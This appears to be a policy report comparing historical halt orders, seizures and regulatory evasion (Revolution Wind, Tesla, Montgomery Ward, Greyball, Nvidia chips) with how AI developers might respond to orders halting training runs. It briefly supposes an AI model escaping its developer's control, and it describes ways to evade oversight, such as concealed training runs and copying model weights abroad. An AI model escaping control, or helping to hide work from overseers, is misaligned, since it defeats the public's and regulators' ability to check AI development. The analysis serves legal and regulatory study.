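A developer that defeated a halt order because officials had explained it badly could therefore face a better-explained order within weeks. The ruling could also help a developer that restarted a halted run as a model that was new in name only. The developer could argue, as the department did, that the injunction did not mention its new action.

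The moratorium resembles a halt that officials might impose on all frontier developers after a serious AI accident. It stopped every deepwater driller in the Gulf, so no company had to stop while a deepwater rival kept drilling. But Feldman objected to that breadth because he saw no rational link between one blowout and treating every rig operator as culpable. AI developers whose own models had caused no harm would surely make the same objection. The government's best answer would be that the developers all train models in similar ways, so their models probably share the same flaw.

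The oil was still there for drillers when their halt ended in October, but an AI developer that paused for as long might find that a foreign competitor had released a better model.

### The wind farm orders of 2025

Revolution Wind is a $6.2 billion wind farm off Rhode Island and Connecticut, half-owned by the Danish company Ørsted. By August 2025 it was about 80% complete, with all its foundations and 45 of its 65 turbines in place. On August 22, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ordered a halt to "all ongoing activities" at sea. The bureau wrote in its *Director's Order* (2025) that the halt was meant to address concerns from a review of wind projects that President Trump had ordered.

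The order cited national security without naming a specific threat. The New Bedford Light pointed out that the bureau had worked with the Defense Department on such concerns before approving the project.

Work stopped the same day. Ørsted told investors about the order that evening, American time, and the joint venture confirmed it was complying while it considered legal action (Schuler, 2025, *Ørsted's Revolution Wind Project Hit with Federal Stop-Work Order at 80% Completion*). The venture sued on September 4, thirteen days after the order, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, according to Global Construction Review. Rhode Island and Connecticut brought their own case.

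Judge Royce Lamberth granted the injunction on September 22. He called the stop-work order "the height of arbitrary and capricious", according to E&E News' *Judge overturns stop-work order for Revolution Wind*.

Power Technology reported that Lamberth put the cost of the delay at about $2.3 million a day. Over 31 days that comes to about $71 million, or slightly more than 1% of the project's cost. Ørsted gave investors a higher figure, $25 million a week, which included indirect costs at Sunrise Wind, its other American project (Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*).

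The schedule was a bigger danger, because Revolution Wind needed a specialised ship that would not be available again until at least 2028. Project officials said they had to decide by September 22 whether to continue at all, and Lamberth ruled that day.

Three months later, on December 22, the administration again ordered work to stop, suspending all five offshore wind farms then under construction for 90 days on national security grounds. It relied on new classified information about turbines interfering with radar, according to The Maritime Executive. Revolution Wind was nearly 90% built, and its lawyer told Lamberth that the delay was costing more than $1.4 million a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Lamberth saw the government's evidence and granted a second injunction on January 12, 21 days after the suspension.

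Sunrise Wind had to wait until early February, about six weeks after the order, for emergency relief. By then all five projects had won it. Sunrise Wind was only 45% complete and reported losing $2.5 million a day, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026).

These rulings suggest that a halt can fail in court even when the government cites classified evidence, although the Washington appeals court deferred to the Pentagon in Anthropic's case. The government's case against Revolution Wind was unusually weak because its own agencies had studied the security question before approving the project, and Lamberth had already thrown out one order against it. Courts would probably be more sympathetic to officials who halted a training run over a newly discovered danger.

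The companies' warnings also deserve some scepticism. In January, Revolution Wind argued that its installation ship could leave on February 22, which gave it 41 days to install the last seven turbines, according to Riviera. It installed the last one in September, so it must have kept the ship longer or found another way to finish. A judge deciding on an emergency request has little time to check such claims. AI developers could make similar claims about reserved chips or a data centre lease, which would be even harder to check.

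Revolution Wind has been running at full capacity since October 2026 (Gallucci, 2026, *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*). Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, is also fully built (Genter, 2026, *Vineyard Wind and Revolution Wind Reach Complete Buildout*). Sunrise Wind has all its foundations in place and is expected to be fully operational in the second half of 2027.

The administration has continued to oppose offshore wind farms. On October 9, it asked a federal court to let it reconsider the government's 2023 approval of Revolution Wind, in a lawsuit that an anti-wind group had brought against the project. The request did not immediately affect operations (Gallucci, 2026, *Trump goes after an offshore wind farm that's already up and running*). The administration later filed motions against the approvals of other offshore wind farms (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ moves to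 revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*).

The wind developers kept winning in court, but their industry shrank. BloombergNEF, a research firm, had expected 39 gigawatts of American offshore wind by 2035 and now expects 5.9. The stop-work orders don't explain the whole drop, since Trump had also suspended new leases. An AI developer might likewise win every case and still find investors less willing to fund its next training run.

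Of these cases, Revolution Wind is the closest financial match for a halted training run. Ørsted had spent billions on a nearly finished project, and expensive equipment sat idle during the halt. But its electricity customers were under contract, so a rival could not easily take them during a month's delay. AI customers can switch to another model much faster, so the daily cost of idle chips would understate a developer's losses.

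### Tesla's Fremont plant

On March 16, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the health officer of Alameda County ordered all but essential businesses to cut back to "minimum basic operations". Breaking the order was a misdemeanour. Tesla kept building cars at its Fremont plant. Tesla (2020) later said in its complaint against the county that it had believed in good faith it was exempt. The county sheriff announced on March 17 that the company was not exempt, but Tesla continued to operate until the end of March 23.

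Tesla's legal argument had some basis. On March 19, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued a statewide order allowing work to continue in sixteen "critical infrastructure" sectors, which Tesla read as including car manufacturing. The company argued that a county could not forbid what the governor had expressly allowed. But Newsom repeatedly said that counties could be stricter than the state, which weakened the argument.

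By early May, Tesla managers and county officials had been working for three weeks towards reopening on May 18, but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted to start sooner. On Saturday, May 9, Tesla sued the county and Musk threatened to move the company's headquarters to Texas or Nevada. On Monday, Musk announced that production had restarted and asked that police arrest only him if they arrested anyone. According to KQED's *As Elon Musk Feuds With Alameda County, Tesla Reopens Fremont Plant* (2020), reporters had already noticed that the employee car park was nearly full, and two workers said production had resumed over the weekend.

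Tesla gave the court no realistic chance to rule before it reopened.

The county notified Tesla that it was breaking the order, but said it hoped to avoid further enforcement. On Tuesday night, after the plant had operated fully all day, officials announced a deal that would let Tesla begin expanding its minimum operations that week and perhaps reopen the following week, if it added some safety measures and infection figures stayed stable. Fremont police would help check that Tesla followed the safety rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The dispute over reopening the Tesla factory may be over* (2020). The county would not comment on whether Tesla had agreed to stop making cars in the meantime, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Operations Can Resume in California if Conditions Are Met*.

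Local officials said the plant was "ramping up" from minimum operations. This wording meant they did not have to punish Tesla or admit that they had backed down.

Full production became official on May 18, the date both sides had been aiming for before Musk intervened, so Tesla's defiance had gained it little more than a week of production. Tesla dropped its lawsuit on May 20 without giving a reason, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Tesla Drops Lawsuit Against Alameda County*.

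The health risk was real but hard to measure. Fox Business' *Teslas' Fremont factory saw over 400 COVID-19 cases between May, December* (2021) cited records of more than 400 cases at the plant, which employed over 10,000 people, but some of the infected workers presumably caught the virus elsewhere.

A training run is more like a half-built wind farm than a car plant, because Tesla was running an established business rather than finishing one large project. But Tesla also believed that each week of closure hurt its finances, and other carmakers were about to reopen. AI developers would feel the same pressure if a halt order applied to them but not to their competitors.

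### Why Tesla defied its order and Ørsted did not

The table counts days from the date of each order.

| Case | First response | Lawsuit | Injunction | Work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, May 2010 | First recorded response was the lawsuit | Day 10 | Day 25 | Allowed from day 137, when the second ban ended |
| Revolution Wind, August 2025 | Stopped on day 0 | Day 13 | Day 31 | Allowed from day 31 |
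| Revolution Wind, December 2025 | Stopped, apparently at once | Before day 21 | Day 21 | Allowed from day 21 |
| Tesla, March 2020 | Kept working, then closed on day 7 | Day 54 | None | Day 56 in defiance, day 63 with permission |

Cost doesn't explain why Ørsted complied and Tesla didn't. Ørsted stopped work twice, even though it was losing millions of dollars a day and risked losing a whole project. Tesla restarted its car plant without permission when it was probably a week away from getting it.

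Who issued the order probably mattered more. Revolution Wind stands on federal seabed and needs the Interior Department's approval for as long as it operates, so Ørsted could have lost the permit it was trying to save if it had openly defied the order. The drillers depended on the same department for their leases and permits. Tesla faced a county health officer whose powers over the plant were temporary, and it could point to a state order that seemed to contradict hers.

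Both Tesla and Ørsted had strong political support. Rhode Island's governor, Dan McKee, publicly defended Revolution Wind, and union leaders estimated that 1,000 workers depended on it, according to News From The States. This support helped Ørsted in court, where Rhode Island and Connecticut won their own injunction against the second order (Spencer Fane, 2026). But McKee could not stop federal officials from enforcing an order. In Tesla's case, enforcement fell to the Fremont police and a county that stood to lose a major employer. Newsom praised the company on the day it reopened, and President Trump had also publicly supported it.

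Jim Wunderman, who led a Bay Area business group, said in KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020) that a florist or bookseller did not have the leverage that Tesla had with 10,000 employees. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, thought the episode set a terrible precedent for the same reason.

Musk's personal risk was also small. State law allowed a fine of up to $1,000 a day or up to 90 days in jail, and he could reasonably doubt that local police would arrest him. An AI executive who wilfully broke an export order would risk a far longer sentence, and federal prosecutors would have much less reason than local officials to worry about local jobs.

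Tesla's employees had less choice about the risk than Musk did. Reich complained that workers who had used up their paid leave had to come in during a pandemic or go without pay. To defy its order, Ørsted would have needed the crews and owners of its installation ships to join in. A developer that rents computing power would likewise need its cloud company's cooperation, but one with its own data centre might need only a small team to keep a run going.

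Musk's temperament probably played a part too. He was also behind X's defiance in Brazil four years later. That is some reason to expect xAI to resist more openly than Anthropic or OpenAI, at least at first.

A federal halt order would be more like the one Ørsted faced, and the developer would probably stop and sue. A state order would be more like Tesla's, especially if the White House publicly opposed it and the developer was a large local employer. State officials would have to decide whether to enforce it, and Alameda County's example suggests that some would prefer to negotiate. If Florida wins its motion against OpenAI, however, the order will come from a judge, who can punish disobedience without waiting for the police or a county health department.

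## Government seizure of Montgomery Ward and the steel mills

American presidents have sometimes taken over private companies when labour disputes threatened wartime production. Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to cooperate with a seizure in 1944, and soldiers carried him out of his office. The steel companies obeyed a seizure order in 1952, challenged it in court the next day and won in the Supreme Court less than eight weeks later.

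### What Avery refused

Montgomery Ward was the second-largest mail-order business in the United States, with more than 600 shops and about 70,000 employees. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, business and union leaders agreed to avoid strikes and lockouts during the war, and President Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board to settle disputes. Most employers and unions accepted its decisions. An appeals court opinion, *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (Evans, 1945), notes that the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases in under three years and sent only 31 to the president for action.

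The Board could not enforce its orders, which one federal court called at most advisory. In 1942, Avery rejected an order on union contract terms and said he would comply only if the president personally told him to. Roosevelt wrote to him, and Avery complied under protest. Yahoo later similarly refused to help with surveillance until a court ordered it to.

The contract ran out in December 1943. Ward refused to renew it, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers covered, and then rejected the Board's order to extend the contract while officials checked this claim. The company was already suing the Board in Washington, where Goldsborough (1944) ruled on *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board* in March. On April 12, the union went on strike in Chicago. About 5,500 people stopped work, and some union members elsewhere refused to deliver to Ward.

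### Two seizures

On April 25, Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to take over Ward's Chicago properties. *Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944) instructed the department to run them on the Board's terms, so the seizure would enforce orders that the Board could not enforce itself. Avery refused to comply. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that Attorney General Francis Biddle had soldiers remove Avery on April 27, and that Avery, who was nearly 70, snarled at Biddle, "You New Dealer!"

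A photograph of two soldiers carrying Avery out appeared on front pages across the country. In a Gallup poll released on May 6, about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake.

Few of Ward's staff followed Avery's example. Time reported that all but the most senior executives stayed in their offices supervising work, although one lesser executive tore down a government poster and went to jail. Avery could still manage most of the company by telephone. According to the American Heritage Center (2018), the government returned the business on May 9, after the workers had voted on their union and before a judge had ruled. Avery had been out of his office for twelve days and had conceded nothing. The union won the vote, but Ward still refused to extend the old contract.

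By December, Ward was defying Board orders in several other cities, and workers in Detroit were on strike. Roosevelt accused Avery of "consistent and wilful defiance" in a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project. This time he sent the Army, which took over properties in seven urban areas on December 28. The War Department had not wanted the job, but officials thought the Commerce Department had handled the first seizure badly.

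Major General Joseph Byron avoided another photograph of soldiers removing Avery by leaving him at his desk and working from the office next door. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reported that Ward's officials refused to hand over the company's books, so Army officers found the records themselves. Avery told reporters that he was still running the company, but by the end of the week he had no work to do.

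The Bend Bulletin's *U.S. Takes Over More Properties Of Ward Firm* (1945) reported that Byron had told his officers to replace anyone who refused instructions, and had taken steps to change the draft status of the people they replaced. A manager who supported Avery could end up in the military. The government has no draft today, but it could threaten the visas of foreign AI engineers.

The Army's official history, Fairchild and Grossman's *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), describes a "complete lack of co-operation" from Ward's management. The Army had to dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and seize further properties it needed to run the first ones. The government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the war, and most managements, unlike Avery's, cooperated.

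The Army left just before midnight on October 18, 1945, after almost ten months. Avery promptly cancelled the union terms it had imposed. Employees kept their pay rises, but a War Department official told Time that the seizure had been "a farce" because Ward would have cancelled the terms however long the Army stayed. Fairchild and Grossman similarly conclude that wartime seizures in general were effective as enforcement only while they lasted. That would be less of a problem for a government that wanted to pause a training run for a few months than for one that wanted to change how a developer worked.

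### Court rulings that settled nothing

On the day of the second seizure, the government asked a federal court in Chicago to declare it lawful. The War Labor Disputes Act let the president seize a plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, Sullivan (1945) ruled on January 27 that a retailer sells goods rather than producing them, so the Act did not cover the seized properties. He also rejected the government's fallback argument that the president could seize the stores under his constitutional war powers.

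Sullivan suspended the ruling while the government appealed, so Ward did not get its stores back. The ruling still slowed the Army down, because officers put off most of the union's main demands for fear of damaging the government's case.

In June, a divided appeals court reversed Sullivan, reading "production" to include handling and transporting goods. Ward appealed again. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot, since the Army had left by then and there was no live dispute to decide. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the statute.

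The argument over "production" resembles the one over whether remote use of Fable 5 was an "export". In both, officials stretched a statute that Congress had written with other businesses in mind. A developer could win such an argument and still spend months under the order, as Ward did.

Biddle also argued that Ward should not be allowed to call itself essential only when that was profitable. The company had filed more than 35,000 applications for priority access to scarce goods, claiming that it needed them for the war effort. The government could use the same argument against an AI developer that has told officials its models are vital to national security. Florida has similarly quoted OpenAI's warnings about AI risk against the company.

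### The steel companies obey and sue

In early 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on new contracts, and the union called a national strike for April 9. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills.

The companies didn't have to change much at first. Sawyer named the company presidents as operating managers for the United States and told them to carry on under his supervision. Truman's order, which FindLaw reproduces with the Supreme Court's opinions, let the companies keep collecting and spending money and paying dividends. The companies worried that Sawyer might impose new terms of employment, including higher pay.

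Justice Hugo Black later wrote that the companies obeyed "under protest". At least three groups of them were before Judge Holtzoff on April 9 (Holtzoff, 1952, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). He refused a temporary restraining order, but a second judge, David Pine, ruled for the companies on April 29.

The government argued that even a short interruption in steelmaking would endanger the country, and that the president had inherent power to prevent one. Pine (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, found no such power in the Constitution. He thought a strike, "with all its awful results", would harm the public less than a court's acceptance of unlimited executive power. He granted preliminary injunctions to all the companies except US Steel, which had asked only that he stop Sawyer from changing the terms of employment.

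The injunction took effect on April 30, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2. That was extremely fast for the Supreme Court, but Sawyer had controlled the mills for almost all of the 55 days.

Black wrote that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had voted against letting presidents seize businesses in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials who wanted to stop a training run quickly might feel the same about the notices and written findings in the FRONTIER Act, but they could not count on judges to accept that as a reason for bypassing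 them.

The companies got their mills back, but the strike they had faced in April then went ahead. It lasted 53 days and ended on much the same terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Jackson's three categories and a halt order

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in Youngstown but wrote separately to explain how a president's power depends on what Congress has done. No other justice joined his opinion, but it has become more influential than Black's. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. The centre promotes Jackson's legacy, but few lawyers would disagree with that description.

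A president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the action. Judges then presume that the action is lawful, and anyone challenging it has a heavy burden. A halt order would fall into this category if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Secretary followed its procedure. The government would first have to persuade a judge that the Act covered the order. It failed to do this in the Montgomery Ward case, where Judge Sullivan ruled that the statute it relied on did not cover the seizure. A developer could also argue that the facts did not meet the Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk, or that the order violated its constitutional rights. It would have little chance of winning by arguing that presidents lack the power to stop AI training.

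Jackson's second category covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president a power. He called it a "zone of twilight" and expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. A halt order issued today without a clear basis in one of the emergency statutes might belong here, since Congress has not said whether a president can stop a domestic training run. The government would have a much stronger case if an AI model had already escaped its developer's control than if it had only a forecast that one might.

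In Jackson's third category, the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is weakest here, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already passed three laws for dealing with such problems and Truman had used none of them.

A developer would argue that a halt order belongs in the third category rather than the second. It could point out that Congress has written detailed rules for export controls and emergency production, and has considered bills to halt AI development without passing any. Those bills are weaker evidence of Congress's will than its 1947 vote against a seizure power, because Congress never voted on them. The government's case would also be weak. The Supreme Court rejected Truman's claim of inherent power while American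 troops were fighting in Korea, so a similar claim about AI would probably fail except in an extreme emergency.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, a halt order that bypassed the bill's procedure would fall into the third category, because the bill makes that procedure exclusive. The president would have less power than now to issue such an order, but more power to issue one that followed the procedure.

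Jackson was also more willing to defer to the president when the government used force "against the outside world" than when it used force in a domestic dispute. Officials would therefore have good reason to present a halt as protection against foreign adversaries, as Lutnick did in his letter about Fable 5. That justification would be harder to believe if the order stopped American engineers from training a model in Texas.

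These categories apply only to presidential power, so they would not help OpenAI against Florida. They also don't excuse a company from obeying while it waits for a ruling. Truman's order turned out to be in the weakest category, but the steel companies obeyed it until the Supreme Court ruled.

### What defiance and litigation achieved

The steel companies got a precedent that has constrained presidents ever since. Avery got sympathetic press coverage and, after the war, freedom from the union terms he hated. Ward won the first ruling on the second seizure even though its managers were refusing to cooperate, so their defiance doesn't seem to have hurt its case before Judge Sullivan. The defiance didn't help much either, because Ward was also suing and could have made the same legal arguments while cooperating.

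Avery refused because he objected on principle to government support for unions, and cost had little to do with it. Ward could have kept its managers in charge, as the steel companies did, and the Army would have been relieved. In an explanation printed in the Bend Bulletin, Ward said it could not "in good citizenship" obey people who had no legal power to command it. An AI executive who thought a halt order unconstitutional might feel just as strongly, but most of the company's managers might try to stay out of the dispute, as Ward's did in April.

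Avery had some power in refusing to cooperate because the government wanted his business to keep running and needed people who understood it. The War Department had the same problem at other companies. When the owners of S. A. Woods, a Boston maker of shells and woodworking machinery, refused to cooperate in 1942, the department had to bring in a Texas manufacturer to run the plants for the rest of the war. In 1941 the department pressed Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker, to replace its managers. Production fell behind again within three months of the government returning the company, and improved only after the old managers regained control.

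A halt order requires much less from executives than a seizure meant to keep a business running. Executives who did nothing, as Avery did, would be complying. If they kept the training run going, soldiers or marshals in the data centre could end it without understanding the model.

The government would still need expert help to keep the developer's older models available to customers during the halt. It would also need to know whether the company had copied the weights to another site. Byron's officers could search Ward's offices for the account books, but a copy of the weights could be in any data centre in the world.

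## Evasion by companies under restriction

Some companies have continued a restricted activity without openly refusing to stop. Uber secretly prevented city inspectors from finding its drivers, which may have been a crime. Nvidia legally redesigned its chips to fall just below export limits and advertised that it was doing so. Chinese AI developers rented chips abroad that they could not legally import, a practice that was legally unclear until the US government restricted it in November 2026.

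### Uber's Greyball programme

Uber began carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. The city told it to stop and sued. Officers posed as passengers to gather evidence, but Uber had identified them and used a software tool called Greyball to show them imaginary cars or cancel their rides. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and refused officers 29 rides in two weeks.

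At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, and the legal team had approved it, according to Gulf News' *How Uber used secret Greyball tool to deceive authorities worldwide*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation that exposed the programme in March 2017. Uber had developed the techniques partly to protect drivers from attacks by taxi companies and their workers, and its engineers later realised they would also work on inspectors. Uber defended the programme by saying that it refused service to people who broke its terms, including opponents who helped officials set up "stings".

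Four current and former employees told the newspaper the story more than two years after the events in Portland. In a December 2014 court filing, a city official had already described booking four Uber rides at a concert hall within half an hour and said that every driver cancelled. But the city does not seem to have worked out why until the article appeared.

Uber gave in and left Portland on December 21, 2014, after the city had asked a federal judge for an emergency order but before the judge ruled. It had used its Greyball software to deceive inspectors for two weeks, so the case is better evidence of how a company might treat a regulator than of how it would treat a court. Uber also faced few consequences in Portland. It got a permit the following April, and the city imposed no further penalties after its 2017 investigation, according to The Register's *Portland posts full report on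 Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017). The US Justice Department reportedly opened its own investigation in May 2017, according to The Drive's *Uber Used 'Greyball' Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds*.

Portland's transportation bureau checked whether Uber had used Greyball again by comparing drivers whom officers had hailed through the app with drivers they had approached in person at the airport, where Uber could not choose which drivers they met. The results were similar, though the bureau warned that it could not prove that Uber had not used the tool again. An earlier city audit had found that transport officials trusted ride-hailing companies' ride data without verifying it. A government policing a training halt would have the same problem if it relied on the developer's logs. Electricity use or a cloud provider's records would be a better check, because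 the developer has less control over them.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The rules limited, among other things, how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose transfer rate was below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had earlier told investors that it expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China, so it had a strong reason to find a product it could still sell there.

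The A800 was essentially an A100 with slower connections. An Nvidia spokesperson said publicly that it met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

After the government banned both new chips in October 2023, Nvidia designed three more that complied, Quartz reported. One research firm expected Nvidia to sell over a million of its next chip for China, the H20, in 2024, for about $12 billion (Fortune, 2024). The H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months before the ban, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In that time, the Chinese developer DeepSeek got the H800s it used to train the models that alarmed Silicon Valley in early 2025.

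Nvidia's redesign defeated much of the rule's purpose, but it is arguably unfair to call this evasion, because officials had set a numerical limit and Nvidia stayed below it. Since Nvidia had committed no offence, the government could only change the rule. It has since loosened the rule as well. In January 2026, it began considering exports of some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, on conditions such as independent testing and customer checks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

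A developer could legally respond to a pause on all training runs above a certain size by planning a run just below the limit. An order that named one company's model would leave less room for this.

### Chinese developers' use of data centres abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. Such renting was also hard to punish, because remote use was not clearly an export.

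Officials first tried to clarify the existing rules, confirming on May 31, 2026, that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. But in the same guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. The bureau did not define "bona fide", as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, so operators largely had to judge for themselves whether they qualified.

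A much stricter rule took effect on November 19. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s would reach it, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

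The rule counts data centres that work as one system together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between linked sites. It also covers an operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau also added licence requirements, citing the risk of diversion, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

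The rule, which came four years after the first chip controls, puts pressure on chip suppliers and data-centre owners, which the United States can punish much more easily than a developer in China. Morrison Foerster says the bureau made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so a company that thought it had moved its computing lawfully may later have to defend that decision.

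Other buyers have hidden their identities. The Institute for Progress reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in violation of US controls. Their manufacturer, TSMC, faced a possible $1 billion fine. Commerce investigators have also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. As of December 1, there were no public charges, according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed told The National (2026) that its business is lawful, and it has opened an internal investigation.

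### Whether penalties and inspections deter companies

Research on ordinary corporate crime gives little support for relying on fines alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of how laws, penalties and regulators affect offending. The table gives its main company-level results from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending. r is a correlation, and d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

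| Measure | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | d = 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Penalties | 10 | r = 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Penalties | 5 | d = 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 8 | d = 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 18 | r = −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | 6 | r = 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

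The results for penalties are compatible with no effect. Inspections and other regulatory policies appeared very effective in the eight studies that compared groups, but ineffective in the 18 that used correlations. Combined measures had a more consistent effect, but their correlation with offending was only 0.114, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Across individuals, companies and regions, only four of the 25 average effects were statistically significant. Less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller.

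*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found much the same pattern in 58 studies, and suggested regular inspections along with some cooperation or education. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates corporate deterrence "Ineffective". That seems too harsh, because it leaves out the result for combined measures and the favourable result for inspections. But the favourable results don't justify heavy reliance either, because "corporate crime" covers everything from a missing report to price-fixing. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) warned that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic.

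Averages also hide large differences between companies. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that many companies broke rules occasionally, some did so often and others never did. It also notes that managers who find oversight excessive or unfair may break rules out of defiance. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, similarly warned, in discussing the June order against Anthropic, that rules which look arbitrary invite "gaming" and selective compliance.

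Almost half of the effects Simpson and colleagues collected concerned environmental offences, and a factory that exceeds its pollution limit has much less at stake than a developer that stands to lose its lead. Still, the research gives some reason to combine penalties with inspection, which the FRONTIER Act's suspension power would not do.

### How a frontier developer differs

A developer that secretly continued a large training run would need many engineers and managers to keep quiet. Some would probably object, and whistleblower laws might protect those who reported the run. But at least 50 people knew about Uber's Greyball program, and it stayed out of the press for more than two years. A leak that slow would come long after a 45-day provisional order had expired and the developer had finished the model.

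Suppliers could notice evasion sooner. R Street argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as hardware that officials can track and sites they can visit, and that a model offered over the internet has none. A training run has such chokepoints because it needs thousands of chips from a few companies and a great deal of power. TSMC's possible fine gives these suppliers a reason to check what their customers are doing. However, a cloud company may see that a developer's chips are busy without knowing whether the developer is using them to train the forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. X's brief return in Brazil was also visible but hard to interpret.

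Foreign offices would help an American developer less than foreign data centres helped Chinese ones. The Chinese companies were mostly beyond the reach of American courts and used a gap in American law. An American developer would still be subject to an order addressed to the whole company, and its executives would presumably still live in the United States. It would also need to have enough spare chips abroad already, because it could not arrange them in a few weeks. An order meant to prevent relocation should expressly mention the model's weights, because the November rule formally removed their separate export classification.

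The vagueness of "training" is a bigger problem. The word can mean the first long run on a huge body of data, later fine-tuning, or a small experiment that tests an idea for the next model. It is less clear whether the word covers using a finished model to produce data for a new one. A numerical limit would settle some of these questions, but companies can design around it, as Nvidia did by making chips that fell just under export limits. The November rule sets a number and counts linked facilities together, which is probably better than relying on either a number or a general description alone.

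### Why a narrow reading is most likely

A frontier developer that evaded a halt order would most likely read the order narrowly and continue whatever its lawyers thought they could defend. This would take little effort and could start the same day. Staff would not have to lie, the company would not have to move any chips, and executives could tell a judge that they had acted in good faith. Executives who concealed prohibited work would risk prison if the order rested on export law, and dozens of employees could report them.

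Public records can't show how common concealment is, because they omit the cases that were never discovered. Companies could more plausibly conceal small projects or internal use of an existing model than a full frontier training run, which would involve more people and chips.

Reading a halt order narrowly also carries risks. Apple read an injunction about its App Store narrowly, and a court held it in contempt. A developer that promptly told officials what work it was continuing would have a much better claim to good faith than one that waited to be found out. Its lawyers' approval would be weaker evidence of good faith, since Uber's lawyers had approved Greyball, a tool the company used to evade regulators.

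## How quickly courts could suspend or enforce a halt order

Between 15 and 20 days after the companies sued, judges blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the 2010 drilling moratorium, the first Revolution Wind order and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. A developer that obeyed a halt order and went straight to court might get a ruling in about three weeks. But the companies won all four cases, and two of the wins brought little immediate relief, because an appeals court suspended the steel injunction on the day it took effect and the Interior Department replaced its drilling ban with a new one within three weeks.

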